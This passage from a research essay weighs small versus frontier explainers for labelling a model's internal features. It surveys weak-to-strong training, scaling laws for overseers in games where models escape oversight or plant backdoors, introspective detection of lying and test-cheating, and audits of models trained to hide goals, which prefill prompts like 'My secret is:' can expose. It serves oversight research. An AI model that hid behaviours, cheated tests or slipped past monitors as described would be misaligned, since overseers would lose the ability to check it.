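If the small model gets 60% right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the large model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the small model and the ceiling, or 0.75 of the gap. A large model that only copied the small one would recover none of it.

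The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, ordinary fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it recovered over 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, where it usually recovered about 10%.

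Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the large model for being confident in its own answers, even where they differ from the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it didn't help on every dataset. EleutherAI later tried several modifications, and only a version of this term showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

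For a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess. Training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, worked better for chess than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. In an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that recovery fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

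These experiments concern labels for tasks, and the result doesn't carry over directly to labels for features. Burns and colleagues think the large model can outperform its teacher because it can already do much of the task, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. A catalogue of feature labels isn't used to train a stronger model that could correct the labels, so if a small explainer writes "chess" for a feature that fires on forced wins, the label stays too broad.

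A lab could also train the strong model on the small explainer's labels. Li and colleagues similarly trained Llama-3.1-8B on Neuronpedia's labels for Llama-3.1-8B's own features, and the model's explanations scored slightly higher in simulation than those labels. It is unclear whether a strong model would refine "chess" to "forced wins", since the training would reward it for writing "chess".

### Oversight across a widening gap

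Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as the other model gets stronger. They had language models play games in which one side tries to escape oversight, and gave each model Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. With G for the overseer's rating at a game and H for its opponent's,

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

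An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. The researchers also took each model's general rating from a public site where people vote on models' answers, and estimated how skill at each game rises with that rating. The table shows the overseer's estimated chance of success when its general rating is 400 points below its opponent's.

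| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden misbehavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other results, but it represents barely any oversight, because a judge who flips a coin would be right half the time.

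These estimates already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed 51% of the time. That is better than having the trusted model check the strongest one directly if the direct check has a 30% chance of success, but worse if it has a 60% chance.

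In the backdoor game, the overseers caught working backdoors from strong and weak models at similar rates, so a more capable opponent isn't always better at hiding. The stronger models won more often only because more of their backdoors worked.

All four games are about behavior, and researchers have yet to measure a similar curve for explanations of internals. Capability also may not be the main limit in every kind of monitoring. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine language models fell about 39 percentage points short of the achievable accuracy on a monitoring task. The shortfall had no detectable link to capability, though a sample of nine models could reveal only a strong link.

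Some recent work on weak supervisors uses the strong model's internals. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning older methods on chat preference data and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days.

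One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, searches the strong model's activations for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. The search needs no labels because it looks for a direction that ranks two answers the same way regardless of the order in which they appear. This doesn't establish which end of the direction means "better", so the method uses the orientation that agrees with the weak model's labels more than half the time.

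This asks very little of the weak model. Suppose its labels are right 60% of the time, verdicts from the correctly oriented direction are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree on

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

of examples. Over 1,000 examples, that is about 580 agreements for the correct orientation and 420 for the reversed one, a difference far too large to be chance. A supervisor that is wrong more often than right would reverse the direction, however, and nearly all the verdicts would then be wrong.

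A method that works on small models may also fail on large ones. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise.

### Reasons to use a small explainer

A small explainer may be able to label most of a large model's features, because it only has to name what each feature's examples have in common.

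A small explainer's low cost matters most when an investigator is searching a model for a particular kind of feature. Checking whether the model has any feature for concealing information, for example, requires first labeling all of its features. An investigator studying one suspicious conversation needs labels only for the few hundred features that fire, and can have the best available model write them.

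Writing explanations costs much less than testing them. At EleutherAI's July 2024 prices, explaining the 5.5 million features in the Gemma 2 9B autoencoders would have cost about $19,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $900 with GPT-4o mini, a difference that would matter little to a large AI company. Testing those explanations by detection would have cost about $300,000 with Claude and $32,000 with Llama 70B, and a company would have to pay again for each new version of its model. Small scorers therefore save more money than small explainers, though $19,000 may still be a lot for academic groups and independent auditors.

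A small explainer can also run on the same machines as the data. The texts that activate a feature may be private conversations, and the activations of an unreleased model are confidential. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) points out that outside auditors usually can't see a model's internals before release. A developer might be more willing to let an auditor run a 4-bit explainer on a single graphics card inside its own systems than to send activations elsewhere. This argument is weaker for developers who audit themselves, because they can run their largest models privately too.

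The remaining argument for small explainers is that they are easier to trust. Explainers can write misleading labels, so it matters which model wrote them. Nested oversight has to start with a model people already trust, and a weak model is a natural choice because it is less capable of complicated deception and easier to test thoroughly.

A small model isn't automatically independent of larger ones. For example, Transluce's 8B explainer was trained on descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote. For an independent check on a new model, an overseer would want an explainer that wasn't trained on output from that model or closely related models, though even a trustworthy explainer can be wrong.

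### The advantage of the model's own weights

The main argument against small explainers is that they may lack the concepts behind a strong model's most important features. OpenAI adds that its explanations describe correlations, not the mechanisms behind them, so even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Dangerous behavior may well appear in unfamiliar situations.

An outside explainer of any size also lacks the subject's privileged access to its own internals. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested how much this access helps detect bad behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to act as an observer that answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. Both roles use the same weights, so the observer can draw on the computation behind the assistant's answers.

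The training rewards the observer for being right about the assistant's behavior. In one exercise, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the response. They then tested the observer on behaviors it hadn't trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

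| Overseer | AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| The assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| The assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super did far worse than the observer, even though they are larger than the model they judged and learned from the same examples as the observer. This suggests that sharing weights helps a great deal, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because both models also did worse than the outside model that only read the transcript. They may have been a poor choice for the job, or the training may have hurt them. The observer beat the transcript reader by only 0.08,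 and that lead disappeared when the overseers reasoned before answering.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that privileged access comes from not needing a conversion and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. If so, better conversions could narrow the gap for small explainers.

Oversight is difficult because the model best placed to explain a suspect model's internals is the suspect model itself. During training, researchers can check an observer's answers against behavior they can produce and recognize, but not against behavior they have never seen.

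A less accurate explainer from another family could still be useful as a cross-check. Suppose the observer misses 20% of bad cases and a small outside explainer misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, only 10% of bad cases get past both. But false alarms add up. If the two wrongly flag 2% and 10% of innocent cases, together they wrongly flag about 12%.

### What labels have added in audits

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and investigators try to find it. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI investigator found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second process pooled the findings of many investigators. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its successes.

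A larger set of games gave less encouraging results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

With chat alone, it found the behavior 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internals. This tool had another model write the openings of many texts, which the target then continued.

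The autoencoder tool ran the target on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. Goodfire, which trained the autoencoder, supplied the feature labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed low-level features, such as those about syntax, and any token whose features had no common theme. Overall, the tool gave little benefit.

The labels did help with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the labels, which mentioned AI governance and led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

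In another case, the labels were relevant but the investigator didn't use them. The target cheated on programming tasks by writing code only to pass the tests, and one label included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A better labeler might not have changed this outcome, because the investigator had to guess what kind of misconduct the label might point to, which is harder than checking a guess.

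Cywiński and colleagues used investigators smaller than their targets. Gemma 3 4B examined versions of Gemma 2 9B that were hiding a word or the user's gender, and Llama 3.1 8B examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was following a secret encoded instruction. The size ratios are about 2 and 9. To choose which features to show the investigator, the researchers ranked them by

score = average activation × log(1 / share of text on which the feature fires)

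With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that fires on a tenth of text scores 4.6. One with an average activation of 1 that fires on one part in 10,000 scores 9.2, so a rare feature can outrank a stronger, more common one.

On ordinary prompts, information from the target's internals raised the investigators' success in most settings. Lists of individual tokens helped more than feature labels, which were often too broad. But starting the target's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:", worked better than either. This revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time.

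The researchers worried that such small investigator models couldn't handle up to 200 labels at once, so they split the work into stages. A catalogue of good labels may therefore have limited use if the model reading it is also small.

Even a strong reader may gain nothing from these tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of a model behaving unexpectedly and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behavior. In one case, misleading parameter names had led the model to make a coding error, so renaming the parameters should have prevented it. Opus did no better with autoencoder features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the prompt and the behavior, but almost never identified one as the cause of the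 other.

These behaviors were simpler than the ones auditors worry about most, and anyone could find the right answer by running the changed prompt. Auditors most need explanations of a model's internals when they have no such check. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, still recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive, including in Anthropic's own safety assessments.

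Results on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the success of interpretability methods depends strongly on how researchers plant the behavior and which layer they examine.

None of these audits compared labels from different models, so they don't show whether a small labeler would have done as well as a large one. AuditBench would be convenient for testing this. Researchers could keep the autoencoder and the investigator fixed, and count how many hidden behaviors the investigator finds using labels from an 8B model and then using labels from a frontier model.

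### Explaining a million features in two passes

A team doesn't have to choose one explainer for everything. Suppose a small model can explain a feature for 1 unit and a frontier model for 10, so explaining a million features with the frontier model would cost 10 million units. Instead, the small model explains all of them, and the frontier model redoes the 20% with the lowest scores:

1,000,000 × 1 + 200,000 × 10 = 3,000,000

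This leaves out scoring, which can take more compute than everything else. A detection test takes about 17 times as many tokens as an explanation, so if the small model also did the scoring, that would add about 17 million units and eliminate the saving.

The embedding model with 400 million parameters would add only about 0.2 million units, assuming the small explainer has 8 billion parameters and cost is proportional to the amount of arithmetic. Its scores are cruder, but scoring a good explanation too low wastes only 10 units.

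Wrong explanations that score well are a more serious problem. Suppose 100,000 of the small model's explanations are badly wrong, and 60,000 of them score low enough to be sent to the frontier model. The other 40,000, which would include explanations like "chess" for forced wins or "Spanish text" for Catalan, would be accepted without further review. One in 20 of the 800,000 accepted explanations would then be badly wrong, and people would be more likely to trust these errors because they scored well.

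Explanations of dangerous features could easily be worse than average, because the small model may describe these features too broadly and still score well. If it describes 30 dangerous features too broadly and 25 of those explanations score well, the frontier model can correct at most the other five.

To estimate the error rate, the team could have the frontier model recheck 5,000 of the accepted explanations, chosen at random. This would use 50,000 units, less than 2% of the original total. The team would expect to find about 250 errors, which would put the error rate between 4.4% and 5.6% with 95% confidence.

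When the two models disagree, a test on the subject model can help settle the question. The frontier model writes chess positions with and without a forced win, and the team checks which ones activate the feature.

By itself, the recheck would correct only 250 of the 40,000 errors, and the chance that it includes even one of the 25 dangerous features is about one in seven. Even if all 5,000 rechecked explanations were right, as many as 480 of the 800,000 could still be wrong, at the same level of confidence.

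It is most useful for showing where the errors are. Suppose 40% of the errors are in explanations about mathematics and code, which make up 10% of the accepted explanations. Sending all 80,000 to the frontier model would use another 800,000 units and could correct 16,000 errors. The total before scoring would be 3.85 million units, still well under half the number needed to use the frontier model for everything.

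The team should also send the frontier model any feature that is unusually active during a suspicious incident, whatever its score. There would be few of these, and choosing them doesn't depend on the small model's explanations being right.
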